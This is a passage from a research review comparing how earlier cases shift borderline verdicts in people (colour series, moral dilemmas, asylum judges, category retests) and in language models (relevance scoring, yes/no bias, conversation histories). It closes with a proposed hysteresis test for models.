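The models scored the whole batch in one reply, so they had already written scores for the earlier documents when they scored the later ones. If they had tended to repeat high scores, documents that followed relevant ones would have scored higher. For most models, any such tendency was weaker than the effect of contrast with the earlier documents, but the experiment can't measure the two separately.

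In a follow-up, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect by telling models to adopt a personality. They conclude that "high openness" consistently helps, but it reduced the effect in only two of eight set-ups for GPT-3.5, compared with all eight for Llama 3 70B. They didn't check whether the scores became more accurate.

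Yao and colleagues tried to measure the effect of a model's own verdicts, but the result was inconclusive. DeepSeek decided three clear-cut cases and then one of 32 borderline requests in the same conversation. Its approval rate for the borderline requests was 9.4 percentage points lower after approvable cases than after deniable ones, but the interval for the difference included zero (−26.8 to 5.4). Opposing effects from the facts of the earlier cases and from DeepSeek's own decisions could explain the weak result.

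### After a run of "yes" or "no"

Temkit used much longer histories. The models judged whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was a healthy choice. Each of 63 test items appeared either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or an even mix. Temkit planned ten runs for every combination and made 84,088 calls to 12 models, though quotas cut short the tests of two Gemini models.

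Temkit prepared the earlier answers, though they looked like the model's own. They were correct verdicts on clearly good or clearly bad items, so a history full of "no" was also full of bad code, abusive comments or unhealthy meals.

Temkit's data do not match its conclusion that a history pulls the next verdict towards the history's most common answer. Its bias score is the change in the share of a target answer when an item follows a history instead of being judged alone. The target is "yes" after mostly-"yes" histories and "no" after the other two kinds. So after a one-sided history, a positive score means a shift towards that history's most common answer, and a negative score means a shift away from it.

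| History | Target answer | Bias score | Change in "yes" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | "No" | −11.3 points | +11.3 points |
| Even mix | "No" | −10.1 points | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | "Yes" | +5.3 points | +5.3 points |

The three scores average −5.4 points, which is Temkit's headline figure of −0.054. Every kind of history made "yes" more likely, and mostly-"no" histories did so most. Temkit interprets the minus sign as a move towards "no", but after mostly-"no" and mixed histories, a negative score means fewer "no" verdicts.

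Other results in the paper confirm this reading. When GPT-4.1 Nano reviewed code with no history in the prompt, the probability that its answer began with "yes" was 13%. This probability rose after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories. Llama 3.2 3B did the same. Temkit also lists five forum comments that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected in all ten runs when it judged them alone. After ten mostly-"no" turns, it accepted all five in every run. One of them read "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" Temkit acknowledges that these verdicts moved away from the history.

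Earlier judgements seem to have two effects. Having any history of judgements made models more lenient. There was also a contrast effect, with "yes" about six points more common after mostly-"no" histories than after mostly-"yes" ones. This agrees with the effect of facts on refunds and with threshold priming in most of the batches. A borderline comment may look acceptable after a series of threats and insults. The prepared "no" answers may still have pulled verdicts towards "no", but if so, the contrast with the bad items had a stronger effect.

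Temkit tested whether any conversation would make models more lenient by replacing the 50 earlier judgements with questions such as "What is the capital of France?" In code review, a mixed history of judgements had raised the share of "yes" verdicts by 30 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and 45 for Llama 3.2 3B. The factual questions raised it by only 5 points for GPT-4.1 Nano, which could be chance, and 18 for Llama 3.2 3B. So most of the leniency came from seeing other items judged. Perhaps the models applied an unrealistically strict standard for "production-ready" until they saw examples of code that passed.

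### Uncertain items

The shifts were larger on items the models were unsure about, while verdicts on clearly bad items hardly changed. Temkit's statistical model implies that, on items labelled ambiguous, the share of "yes" rose by about 21 points after mostly-"no" histories, 16 after mixed ones and 4 after mostly-"yes" ones. The contrast effect on these items was therefore about 17 points (21 minus 4), nearly three times the overall figure.

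Sorting the items by baseline uncertainty shows a similar pattern. The average score was −4.1 points for items that got the same verdict in every run when judged alone, and −13.5 points for items whose verdicts were most evenly split (entropy above 0.72 bits). Under the log-odds formula, a constant bias would produce a pattern like this. Earlier cases can still shift a unanimous verdict, as the five forum comments show.

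Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between baseline uncertainty and the size of the shift, ignoring its direction. Part of that correlation comes from chance, as with the edited Reddit posts, because at an even split two sets of ten runs differ by about 18 points on average by chance alone.

Overall, a history changed the most common verdict in 15.3% of the combinations that Temkit compared. The figure was 29.3% for code and 6.4% for meals. Chance alone would have produced some of these changes, but the total is large enough to support Temkit's advice to judge each important case in a fresh conversation.

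### Longer and more negative histories

Fifty earlier turns had about the same effect as five. The correlation between history length and the bias score was essentially zero overall and at most very weak within each kind of history. Temkit didn't try fewer than five turns, so the shift may be complete after one turn or build up over several. The one exception was Llama 3.2 3B in a follow-up on code review, where its probability of "yes" was 4 points higher after 50 mostly-"no" turns than after five, and 13 points higher after 50 mostly-"yes" turns than after five.

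Temkit then placed five mostly-"no" turns at the start, at the end or throughout a 50-turn history and found nearly the same score each time, between −36 and −39 points. Temkit concludes that five one-sided turns are enough, wherever they occur. But the other 45 turns were mixed, and 50 mixed turns had already produced an average score of about −38 for the same two models on code review. The five mostly-"no" turns may therefore have had no effect in any position.

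Negative histories did have stronger effects. Ignoring direction, the average shift was 16.9 points after mostly-"no" histories and 11.1 after mostly-"yes" ones, a ratio of 1.52. Temkit suggests that models lean towards "no" and that negative histories reinforce this. That explanation fails if negative histories mainly produced more "yes" verdicts. A simpler explanation is that leniency and contrast both favour "yes" after mostly-"no" histories but oppose each other after mostly-"yes" ones.

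Averaging the three scores also makes it hard to compare models. A model that says "yes" 12 points more often after every history scores −12, −12 and +12, for an average of only −4. Temkit reports averages of −12.0 for GPT-4.1 Nano, −3.8 for GPT-5.2 and −4.1 for Claude Opus 4.6. These averages alone don't establish Temkit's conclusion that larger models are harder to sway, though it may be true. Temkit calls Qwen3 4B "contrarian", but its average is small and positive, and Temkit defines positive scores after one-sided histories as shifts towards those histories.

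### Answers that the software could not read

Temkit sorted the replies into "yes" and "no" with software, which failed on 7.09% of them. Most of the failures came from two models, Qwen3 30B (28.4% of its replies) and Claude Opus 4.6 (22.3%), which often gave conditional answers such as "This depends on ...". Excluding these answers may remove some of the most informative replies, since "it depends" is a natural answer to a borderline case. Failures were also more common for items judged alone (9.7%) than after a history (6.3% to 7.4%), so the groups being compared lost different shares of their replies.

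Temkit tested how much the unreadable replies could change the overall effect size, which is the average bias score divided by its standard deviation. The reported value is −0.17, with or without Claude Opus 4.6. Assigning every unreadable reply the answer that most weakened the effect gave −0.025, and assigning the opposite answers gave −0.32. Both extremes are unlikely. The range applies to the combined score, so it doesn't show how much the unreadable replies could change the shift after each kind of history.

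## How consistent are people on borderline cases?

People change their verdicts on borderline cases too. Psychologists asked students the same questions about ordinary categories twice, about a month apart. The students changed 10% to 19% of their answers, most often for items near a category's boundary. The order of the cases also shifts people's verdicts on colours, moral dilemmas and asylum claims, though not always in the same direction.

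### The same question a month later

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave 30 students 540 questions about whether an item belongs to a category, such as whether an apple is a fruit. The students answered the questions again about a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category.

The students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They were much less consistent about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends. *A probabilistic threshold model* (Verheyen, Hampton and Storms, 2010) gives an example from the data. Everyone said in both sessions that a car is a vehicle and an apartment isn't. For "parachute", which had an average typicality of 4.38 out of 10, 52% of the answers were "yes", and 30% of the students changed their answer between sessions.

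Across all the questions, the students changed 12% of their answers. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh found a rate of 10% when they replicated the result in 2006. Verheyen, White and Égré report both figures in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (2019) and also ran their own test. Sixty Belgian students judged 132 items, most of them borderline, twice, about a month apart. They changed 16% of their answers about fish, sports and tools. For categories that serve a particular purpose, such as things you rescue from a burning house, they changed 19%, but the difference could be due to chance. Only eight items got the same answer from every student both times, all of them clear members of their category, such as "trout", "tennis" and "hammer".

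Verheyen, White and Égré suggest two reasons why their rates are higher than the earlier ones. They chose categories for which people were known to use different criteria, and they counted a switch between "yes" or "no" and "unknown" as a change.

A retest after a month doesn't isolate chance variation. Some students may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent. Others may have changed their minds because of something they learned in the meantime.

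### Disagreement between people

Two moderators can disagree about a comment even though each would give the same verdict every time. Likewise, a judge's dissent doesn't show that any of the judges would rule differently on the same case next month.

Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, gives the example of a group in which 60% of people say that chess is a sport. Each person might be unsure and have a 60% chance of saying "yes", or 60% might firmly believe that chess is a sport while the rest firmly believe that it isn't. A single survey can't distinguish these possibilities, but a retest can, because 48% of people would change their answer in the first case and nobody would in the second.

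The answers about parachutes fall between the two extremes. If every student had had a 52% chance of saying "yes", about half would have changed their answer, but only 30% did. That could happen if, for example, six in ten students answered at random and the other four had a firm view. This is a rough estimate, since there were only 30 students and 30% of them is nine people.

Overall, students in McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment also disagreed with each other more often than with their own earlier answers, but not by a huge factor. Students changed 12% of their answers, and 17% of answers differed from the majority answer to the question. The 12% compares pairs of answers, so the 17% must be converted to a pairwise rate, as with the models' flip rates. After conversion, two students disagreed on between 17% and 28% of the questions, depending on how the disagreement was spread.

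### Why the same person changes their answer

Hampton's explanation is that people judge how similar an item is to their idea of the category and say "yes" if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The threshold can differ between people and move from one occasion to the next. Suppose a student sets the threshold at 5.5 on a ten-point scale in the first session and 4.5 in the second. An item that scores 5 changes from "no" to "yes", while items that score 2 or 9 keep the same answer.

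The idea fits the data well. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's results and found that the share of "yes" answers rose with typicality along an S-shaped curve. After he transformed the shares to straighten this curve, their correlation with typicality was 0.93. Some items deviated from the curve, for example because people didn't know them well or because they looked like members of the category but weren't.

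The correlation supports the idea that one scale underlies both typicality and membership, but it doesn't show that anyone's threshold moves. Verheyen, Hampton and Storms point out that the theory gives no reason why a student would use a different threshold a month later. They propose that the threshold stays put and the decision itself is partly random:

log-odds of "yes" = α × (similarity − threshold)

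where α controls how quickly the answer becomes predictable as an item moves away from the threshold. With α = 1, a student has a 50% chance of saying "yes" to an item exactly at the threshold and would change half of such answers on a retest. For an item three units above it, the chance of a "yes" is 95%, and a retest would change about 9% of answers.

A moving threshold and random decisions can change people's answers to a single item equally often, but they predict different patterns across several items judged together. If the threshold drops, all the changed answers in that category should go from "no" to "yes", whereas random decisions should produce changes in both directions. Hampton mentions an unpublished study in which people's verdicts on two borderline items from the same category were effectively independent, which is hard to reconcile with one threshold that moves for the whole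 category.

### Changing the criteria

A student may also change which criteria they use. Someone who calls chess a sport because it is competitive might think a month later that a sport requires physical effort. Verheyen, White and Égré call this "criterial vagueness". They use "degree vagueness" for uncertainty about how much effort is enough. Psychologists had usually explained changed answers by degree vagueness alone.

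To look for changed criteria, they fitted a statistical model that, for each category, sorts people into two groups by which items they accept. If one group cares about competition and the other about effort, the first will accept chess and darts relatively often. Within each group, strict people accept fewer items than lenient ones, but the order of items from most to least accepted is roughly the same, so the model can separate a change of criteria from a change of threshold.

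The 60 students each judged six categories twice. They changed group between the two judgments in 67 of the 360 cases (19%), and 73% of them did so for at least one category. So a student's criteria usually seem to have stayed the same, even though nearly everyone gave some inconsistent answers.

Even 19% may be too high for ordinary categories. Verheyen, White and Égré caution that their choice of categories probably exaggerates how common criterial vagueness is. Random changes in a student's answers could also move the student from one group to the other. But the students who changed group tended to fit clearly into one group in the first session and into the other in the second.

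In these terms, a judge has unstable criteria if they waver between the two meanings of "physically restrained", and an unstable threshold if they waver over how much a doorway must be blocked to count.

People tend to notice that borderline cases are hard. They answer more slowly and less confidently on them, a finding that Verheyen, White and Égré attribute to Koriat and Sorka (2015).

### A series of colours in two directions

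The dynamic sorites is an experiment based on the paradox of the heap. An experimenter shows someone a series of coloured squares that changes from blue to green in steps too small to notice easily, and asks them to name the colour of each. At some point the person has to switch from "blue" to "green". The experimenter then runs the series backwards to see whether the switch happens at the same place.

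If it does not, people may either keep the starting category for longer (hysteresis) or give it up earlier (enhanced contrast). The table illustrates this with an invented series of 20 squares, where 1 is clearly blue and 20 is clearly green.

| Pattern | From blue to green | From green to blue | Verdict on squares 9 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order effect | "Blue" up to 10 | "Green" down to 11 | Same in both directions |
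| Hysteresis | "Blue" up to 12 | "Green" down to 9 | Always the starting colour |
| Enhanced contrast | "Blue" up to 8 | "Green" down to 13 | Always the new colour |

Hysteresis and enhanced contrast change the verdicts on the same four squares in opposite directions. If half the people in an experiment showed each pattern, the average switch point would be the same for both orders, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that order had no effect.

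Chance can also produce either pattern, because someone whose switch point varies randomly between runs will often switch later in one direction than in the other. As with swapped answers, the experimenter needs repeated runs in each direction to separate the effect of order from chance.

*Soritical Series and Fisher Series* (Égré) describes an experiment by Lindsey, Brown and Raffman that found hysteresis. People judged a series of colours between blue and green and could answer "blue", "green" or "?". They switched at significantly different points depending on the direction of the series, because they kept the colour they started with for longer. Raffman interprets the "?" answers as meaning "borderline". This option lets people leave one colour without moving straight to the other, so an experiment that includes it has more than one switch point in each direction.

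Later work shows a more complicated pattern. In *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color*, Raffman (2017) reports that the experiment found both hysteresis and enhanced contrast. The squares and the lighting stayed the same, so only the order could explain the systematic differences. She argues that without such shifts, vague words could not apply to things that change continuously.

In *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013) also set out to find hysteresis, using colours between green and blue and between yellow and orange. People chose between two colour names in one task and answered "yes" or "no" to a single name in another. Both tasks produced enhanced contrast rather than hysteresis. The effect did not appear when people only matched colours without naming them.

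The lack of an effect in the matching task suggests that enhanced contrast comes from how people apply the words, not from how they see the colours, although a null result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley explain enhanced contrast by distinguishing a strict and a tolerant use of a word. In the strict sense, a borderline square is neither blue nor green, and in the tolerant sense it is both. In these terms, someone who keeps saying "blue" for as long as the word is defensible will show hysteresis, while someone who stops as soon as the square is no longer clearly blue will show enhanced contrast.

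The order effect may also have less interesting causes. Someone who notices that the squares are turning green may expect to switch soon and do so early, while someone who has said "blue" ten times in a row may carry on out of habit. Perception researchers have long known about both problems and often present stimuli in random order to avoid them. That doesn't work here, because the experimenter wants to measure the effect of the order.

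Égré considers whether caution explains hysteresis. People who don't know where the boundary lies might keep their last answer until they have a reason to change it. But he notes that hysteresis also occurs when people are sure of what they see. In one experiment, pairs of dots at opposite corners of an imaginary rectangle lit up in turn, and people saw them move either vertically or horizontally. As the rectangle gradually changed shape, people kept seeing the first kind of motion for longer, although they never doubted which kind it was. Colours near a boundary do cause doubt, so caution could still explain hysteresis there, but it can't explain enhanced contrast, in which people abandon the earlier answer too soon.

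### One neighbour instead of a series

People can classify a borderline case differently when they see it beside another item. Hampton, Estes and Simmons, in *Comparison and Contrast in Perceptual Categorization* (2005), first located each person's boundary between blue and purple by showing colours one at a time. When they then showed two colours side by side, people's verdict on one tended to shift away from the other, so they were less likely to call a borderline colour blue beside a clearly blue one. The effect appeared only when the second colour was relevant to the question. It also occurred with pictures from familiar categories, and further tests indicated that it was not merely optical.

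These results fit a model in which people shift their boundary between blue and purple towards the average of what they are looking at. A clearly blue square would move the boundary towards blue, so the borderline square would fall on the purple side. The month-long retests have no similar cause for the boundary to move.

Other experiments found that people contrast an item with the one shown just before it. Hampton, Estes and Simmons describe one in which people learned to sort ten tones into five low and five high ones. They classified the fifth-lowest tone correctly more often after the highest tone than after the lowest. In another experiment, people who had just seen a man's face were more likely to see an equal blend of that face and a woman's as female.

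According to one theory, very similar neighbours produce assimilation and dissimilar ones produce contrast, because people want to treat near-identical things alike. That would explain hysteresis in a gradual series, where each square closely resembles the last. The enhanced contrast that Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley found is harder to explain this way, unless people compare each square with the clear example at the start rather than the previous one.

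### Moral dilemmas

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order in which philosophers see cases affects their moral judgements. They gave pairs of hypothetical cases to 324 professional philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside academia. One pair came from the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by sacrificing one. People usually find it more acceptable to divert the trolley onto the one person than to push someone in front of it.

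The order of the cases affected all three groups to a similar degree. People were more likely to rate the two actions as equally bad if they had judged the pushing case first. The order also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so some of them may have adjusted a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given.

In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to pause and think about other versions of the case before answering, but this did not reduce the order effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or that they already had a stable opinion, were no less susceptible to it.

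Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering Effects, Updating Effects, and the Specter of Global Skepticism*, object that an order effect need not be irrational. People may learn something about the diverting case from the pushing case, for example that both involve killing one person to save others. It would then be reasonable to judge the diverting case more harshly when it comes second. But people who have seen both cases have the same information in either order, so an order effect on the principles they endorse afterward is harder to justify.

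These experiments compare different people who saw the cases in different orders, rather than testing the same person twice. Opposite shifts cancel out, so the difference between groups gives only a minimum for the share of people whose verdicts depended on the order. The trolley cases also concern a conflict between values rather than the boundary of a single vague category.

### Asylum claims and baseball pitches

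Officials can be biased against repeating their previous decision. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, analysed about 150,000 decisions by 357 American asylum judges. Judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject a claim if they had approved the one before. The effect was stronger after a run of similar decisions and among judges who were neither very lenient nor very strict.

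Nobody knows the right verdict in each asylum case, so the analysis depends on the order of the cases being unrelated to their merits. Baseball is a better check because cameras record where each pitch crosses the plate. Among pitches in the same location, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike. The effect was more than twice as large for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, as the log-odds formula predicts for a constant bias. These pitches are borderline only in the looser sense, since a measurement can settle whether they were strikes.

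Chen, Moskowitz and Shue also found the effect among loan officers in an experiment in India. It was weaker when the officers had stronger incentives to be accurate. The researchers think the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely, best explains the effect. A judge who has just approved a claim may expect the next one to be weak. But the researchers cannot fully rule out contrast, in which a strong claim makes the next one look weaker by comparison. The two explanations are hard to separate because judges usually approve the stronger claims.

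In moral dilemmas, people's later verdicts moved towards their earlier one, whereas asylum decisions moved away from the previous decision. One possible reason is that the two trolley cases obviously raise the same issue and people want to look consistent, while two asylum claims come from unrelated people.

### When clear cases become rare

The boundary can also move as the mix of cases changes. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people hundreds of dots, one at a time, with colours from very purple to very blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue part of the range. When that share fell to 6%, people began to call borderline dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

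People also saw more of the neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and rejected more of the harmless research proposals when unethical ones became rare. In the experiments with coloured dots, the effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to stay consistent.

Contrast with recent cases could explain much of this. When most of the preceding dots are purple, a borderline dot looks blue by comparison, even if the person's idea of blue hasn't permanently changed. The effect also depends on whether people learn the right answer. *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that when people received feedback on their answers, rarity instead made them less willing to apply the rare category. Officials who decide vague cases seldom get such feedback.

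## Do models show the same order effects as people?

In both models and people, earlier cases and small changes to the question shift verdicts most when the case is borderline. Verdicts in both sometimes move towards earlier cases and sometimes away from them, but memory and the length of the series seem to affect models and people differently. Nobody appears to have published a dynamic sorites experiment on a language model, so it is unknown whether models show hysteresis or enhanced contrast.

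| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Where the effects are largest | Near the boundary, for example on close baseball pitches | Near the boundary, or near the model's own tie |
| Direction | Hysteresis and enhanced contrast with colours, assimilation in trolley cases, reversal in asylum decisions | Towards recorded verdicts, often away from the facts of earlier cases |
| Longer series | Stronger after a run of similar asylum decisions | About the same after 5 and 50 earlier turns |
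| Earlier cases out of sight | People still remember them | No effect in a fresh prompt |

Most of these findings come from separate experiments that tested people and models on different cases, so they can't show whether the effects are equally strong in both. Only a few studies have given people and models the same questions.

### "No" to both questions

In the first experiment of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans judged 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the good of a group. Dolan (2025) describes the design in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing, than people did.

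Unlike people, the models also said "no" too often. In an example from 404 Media, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model may say "no" both when asked whether you leave the call to help and when asked whether you stay on it. Cheung and colleagues found both biases in the models again when they reworded the dilemmas and recruited 474 new participants, and again when they used dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. People's answers stayed relatively stable.

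Survey researchers usually worry that respondents will agree with whatever they are asked. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for this tendency in models and instead reported a preference for "no", even when "no" meant agreement.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested newer models with the kind of crossed design described earlier. The experiment made 1.35 million calls, using 20 dilemmas and ten models, some at several levels of reasoning. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when that meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". The word accounted for 70 of those points and its position for the other 21. When Huang used neutral labels such as A and B, the model had no clear preference for affirming or rejecting what the question proposed.

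GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost the reverse pattern. Without reasoning, it had a gap of only 8 points in the yes-or-no format, which could be due to chance. With neutral labels, it favored the affirmative verdict by 42 points, whether the question asked if it approved or if it opposed. A bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled out this preference in the yes-or-no format.

A study that used only yes-or-no questions would therefore conclude that Luna, like people, has no yes–no bias. Huang didn't test people with the crossed design, so people's stable answers might also hide preferences that cancel out. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) raise a related objection to earlier comparisons between models and people. They found that how the options were presented had distorted the results, and that even changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and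 "(B)" could affect a model's answers.

### Two questions in two orders

In a 1997 Gallup poll, the order of two questions affected people's answers. When Gallup asked about Bill Clinton first, 50% of respondents called him honest and trustworthy, and 60% then said the same of Al Gore. When it asked about Gore first, he got 68% and Clinton got 57%. Each man's rating was closer to the other's when he came second, an effect called assimilation.

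In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) uses the poll to introduce a regularity that other researchers found across 72 datasets, mostly national surveys. The share of people who answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other is nearly the same in both orders. In the Gallup poll, that share was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. Probability theory doesn't require this, because different people answered in each order.

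Kang tested 18 pairs of questions on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For each pair, Kang inserted each possible first answer into the conversation in turn and measured the model's probabilities for the second answer. The regularity found in people did not hold for 13 of the 18 pairs.

This is weak evidence of a difference between models and people. On 17 of the pairs, the model usually gave one answer a probability above 99%. A model this certain behaves more like one respondent than like a poll, where a 50% result comes from many people with different opinions. On four of the 13 pairs with lettered options, swapping the letters changed whether the regularity held.

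In an older experiment, the psychologists Tversky and Gati had two groups of people rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries from 0 to 20. The two groups saw the countries in each pair in opposite orders. People gave higher ratings when the less prominent country came first, as in "How similar is North Korea to China?" Uprety, Liu and colleagues repeated this with eight models, four temperatures and three wordings, for a total of 96 settings, in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024).

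They counted a setting as human-like if the model showed the same asymmetry as people when it saw one order at a time and no significant difference when it saw both orders in one prompt. They report nine such settings, but their table lists eight. With 96 tests at the 5% level, about five would show the human asymmetry by chance, and the smallest p-value in the table is 0.017, so the results hardly support their conclusion that GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B match people in some settings. They also assumed, without testing, that people who see both orders would give the same rating twice.

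### Near the boundary

Huang's results show why the choice of cases matters when comparing models with people. Huang first estimated how strongly each model favoured one course of action, using numerical ratings instead of yes-or-no questions. This stance, θ, runs from −1 to 1. The probability of choosing that course in a forced choice then follows the formula

log-odds = (θ ± m) / s

where m is the bias that the format adds or subtracts and s is how gradually the model's choices change as its stance changes. This is the earlier log-odds formula, with θ/s as the evidence and m/s as the bias.

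The same m can look large or small depending on the new parameter, s, which reflects how decisive the model is, and on how many test cases are close for it. If m is 0.1 and the model is undecided (θ = 0), reversing the bias changes the probability by 5 percentage points when s is 1 and by 76 points when s is 0.05. At θ = 0.6, reversing the bias hardly changes the model's choice when s is 0.05.

Gemini 3 Flash was almost evenly split between the answers on only three dilemmas, and its average bias was small because two substantial biases in opposite directions largely cancelled out. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was almost evenly split on 17 of 18 dilemmas, so its small average is much better evidence that the format had little effect. Comparing people's average bias with a model's on the same dilemmas can also mislead, because people and the model may be almost evenly split on different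 dilemmas.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared human category data, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's, with the internal representations of words in more than 40 models. Grouping words by these representations roughly reproduced the human categories, but for most models the correlation with people's ratings of how typical each item is was below 0.2. People's answers are least stable for items of intermediate typicality, so if models order the items differently, their answers may be unstable on different items. However, the study measured internal representations, and a model's verdicts could match people's better than these do.

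In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) found evidence that context affects uncertain cases especially strongly. They had 12 models choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. The prompt first presented the purchase either as a treat, for example by saying that the shopper had earned a small reward, or as a practical matter. Every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase was presented as a treat, on average more than twice as often. Research on people finds a shift in the same direction.

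The effect was strongest for products that were neither clearly practical, like dish soap, nor clearly for pleasure, like watercolour paints. A constant bias could produce this pattern if the models were also less certain about the products in between. Sun and colleagues therefore also compared the shift in log-odds with the model's certainty without any cue. A constant bias would shift the log-odds equally in every case, but the shift was smaller when the model was more certain. This suggests that the S-shaped curve doesn't fully explain the pattern. The study tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

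### Towards or away from earlier cases

Sun and colleagues also put eight earlier purchases into the prompt without saying what the shopper had chosen. The models chose the premium version of the next product 49% of the time when all eight purchases were practical and 74% of the time when all eight were treats. This is assimilation, whereas earlier refund requests without decisions had produced contrast when their facts called for approval. The results differ possibly because earlier purchases suggest what the shopper cares about, while earlier refund requests set a standard that the new request has to meet.

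The experiment always used eight purchases, so it shows that the mix matters but didn't test the effect of the series' length. Temkit's models and the asylum judges differ on this point, but the findings don't necessarily conflict, because Temkit tested no history shorter than five turns.

The contrast effect in Temkit's data roughly parallels the experiment in which people called more dots blue once blue dots became rare, though the prepared answers may have contributed to the effect. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* argues that AI models should show the same shift as people if they are to serve as theories of human thinking. There seems to be no published test designed to look for this shift in large language models.

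### Similar verdicts, different causes

A model can make the same choices as a person for different reasons. Sun and colleagues tested this with an economic theory in which people decide what kind of purchase they are making and then change how much weight they give to price and quality. According to the theory, someone buying a treat should care less about price and more about quality. Across combinations of ten models and five kinds of cue, both weights changed as the theory predicts in only 26% of cases, and both moved the opposite way in 12%.

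The models' choices usually moved in the direction expected of people, but without the change in priorities that the theory proposes for people. But Sun and colleagues had no matched human sample and relied on the theory and earlier experiments for what people would do. People might not have shown both changes with these cues either.

The models' yes–no bias may come from their training. In a fourth experiment that Dolan describes, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases. The version without this training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. People's preference for inaction almost certainly has a different origin. But under Huang's formula, chatbot training could instead expose a bias that was already there, if it makes a model more decisive.

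People and models also differ in what they carry over from earlier cases. Someone judging a series of colours may have tired eyes, remember the last few answers and expect a change soon. A model that judges each case in a fresh prompt has no information about the previous ones. If a chatbot seems to remember an earlier conversation, the software has put some record of it into the prompt.

Any hysteresis in a model must therefore come through the prompt. This makes the cause easier to investigate than in people, because an experimenter can delete or rewrite a model's earlier verdicts but cannot erase a person's memory of their own.

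### A hysteresis test for models

A suitable test could ask a model to judge whether a thief "physically restrained" a cashier, in the legal sense. The thief is unarmed and stands in the only doorway of a storeroom while the cashier is inside. Across 21 versions of the case, the gap beside him shrinks from 100 cm to nothing in steps of 5 cm, and all other facts stay the same.

| Condition | What precedes each case | What it measures |
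|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Nothing | The model's usual boundary and its chance variation |
| Upwards and downwards, verdicts shown | The earlier cases in order, with the model's verdicts | The combined effect of facts and verdicts |
| Upwards and downwards, verdicts hidden | The earlier cases in order, without verdicts | The effect of the facts alone |
| Shuffled, verdicts shown or hidden | The earlier cases in random order | The effect of having seen other cases, whatever their order |

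Each case should be a separate turn in the conversation, because putting many cases into one prompt creates other order effects. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) found that every model tested was at least 40 percentage points more accurate with the best arrangement of the cases in a prompt than with the worst.

The experimenter should repeat each series many times and compare how often the model says "restrained" for the same gap in each direction. Recording only the first change of verdict would mislead. Suppose a model ignores the earlier cases, has a 50% chance of saying "restrained" at the 11th case, and the log-odds of that answer rise by 0.5 with each step up. Going up, its first "restrained" will typically come at the 9th case, because it has already had several chances to say it. Going down, its first "not restrained" will typically come at the 13th. This would look like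 enhanced contrast even though order has no effect.

Judging the cases in isolation is just as important. In the refund experiment, DeepSeek was stricter when shown correctly decided past cases than when shown none, and past denials had a larger effect than past approvals. If a gradual series had the same effect, the model would approve the same request more often after starting from clear approvals than from clear denials, which would look like hysteresis. Only a comparison with the isolated cases would show that the model had become stricter in both directions.

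Comparing the shown and hidden conditions would indicate whether the model's earlier verdicts affect its later ones. Kang's method allows a stricter test, in which the experimenter writes "restrained" or "not restrained" after the same earlier case and checks how each affects the next verdict. The experimenter should also vary the labels and their order, as Huang did, so that a preference for one answer isn't mistaken for a legal boundary. If a model switches from almost never answering "restrained" to almost always answering it between neighbouring cases, the steps near that switch should be smaller than 5 cm.

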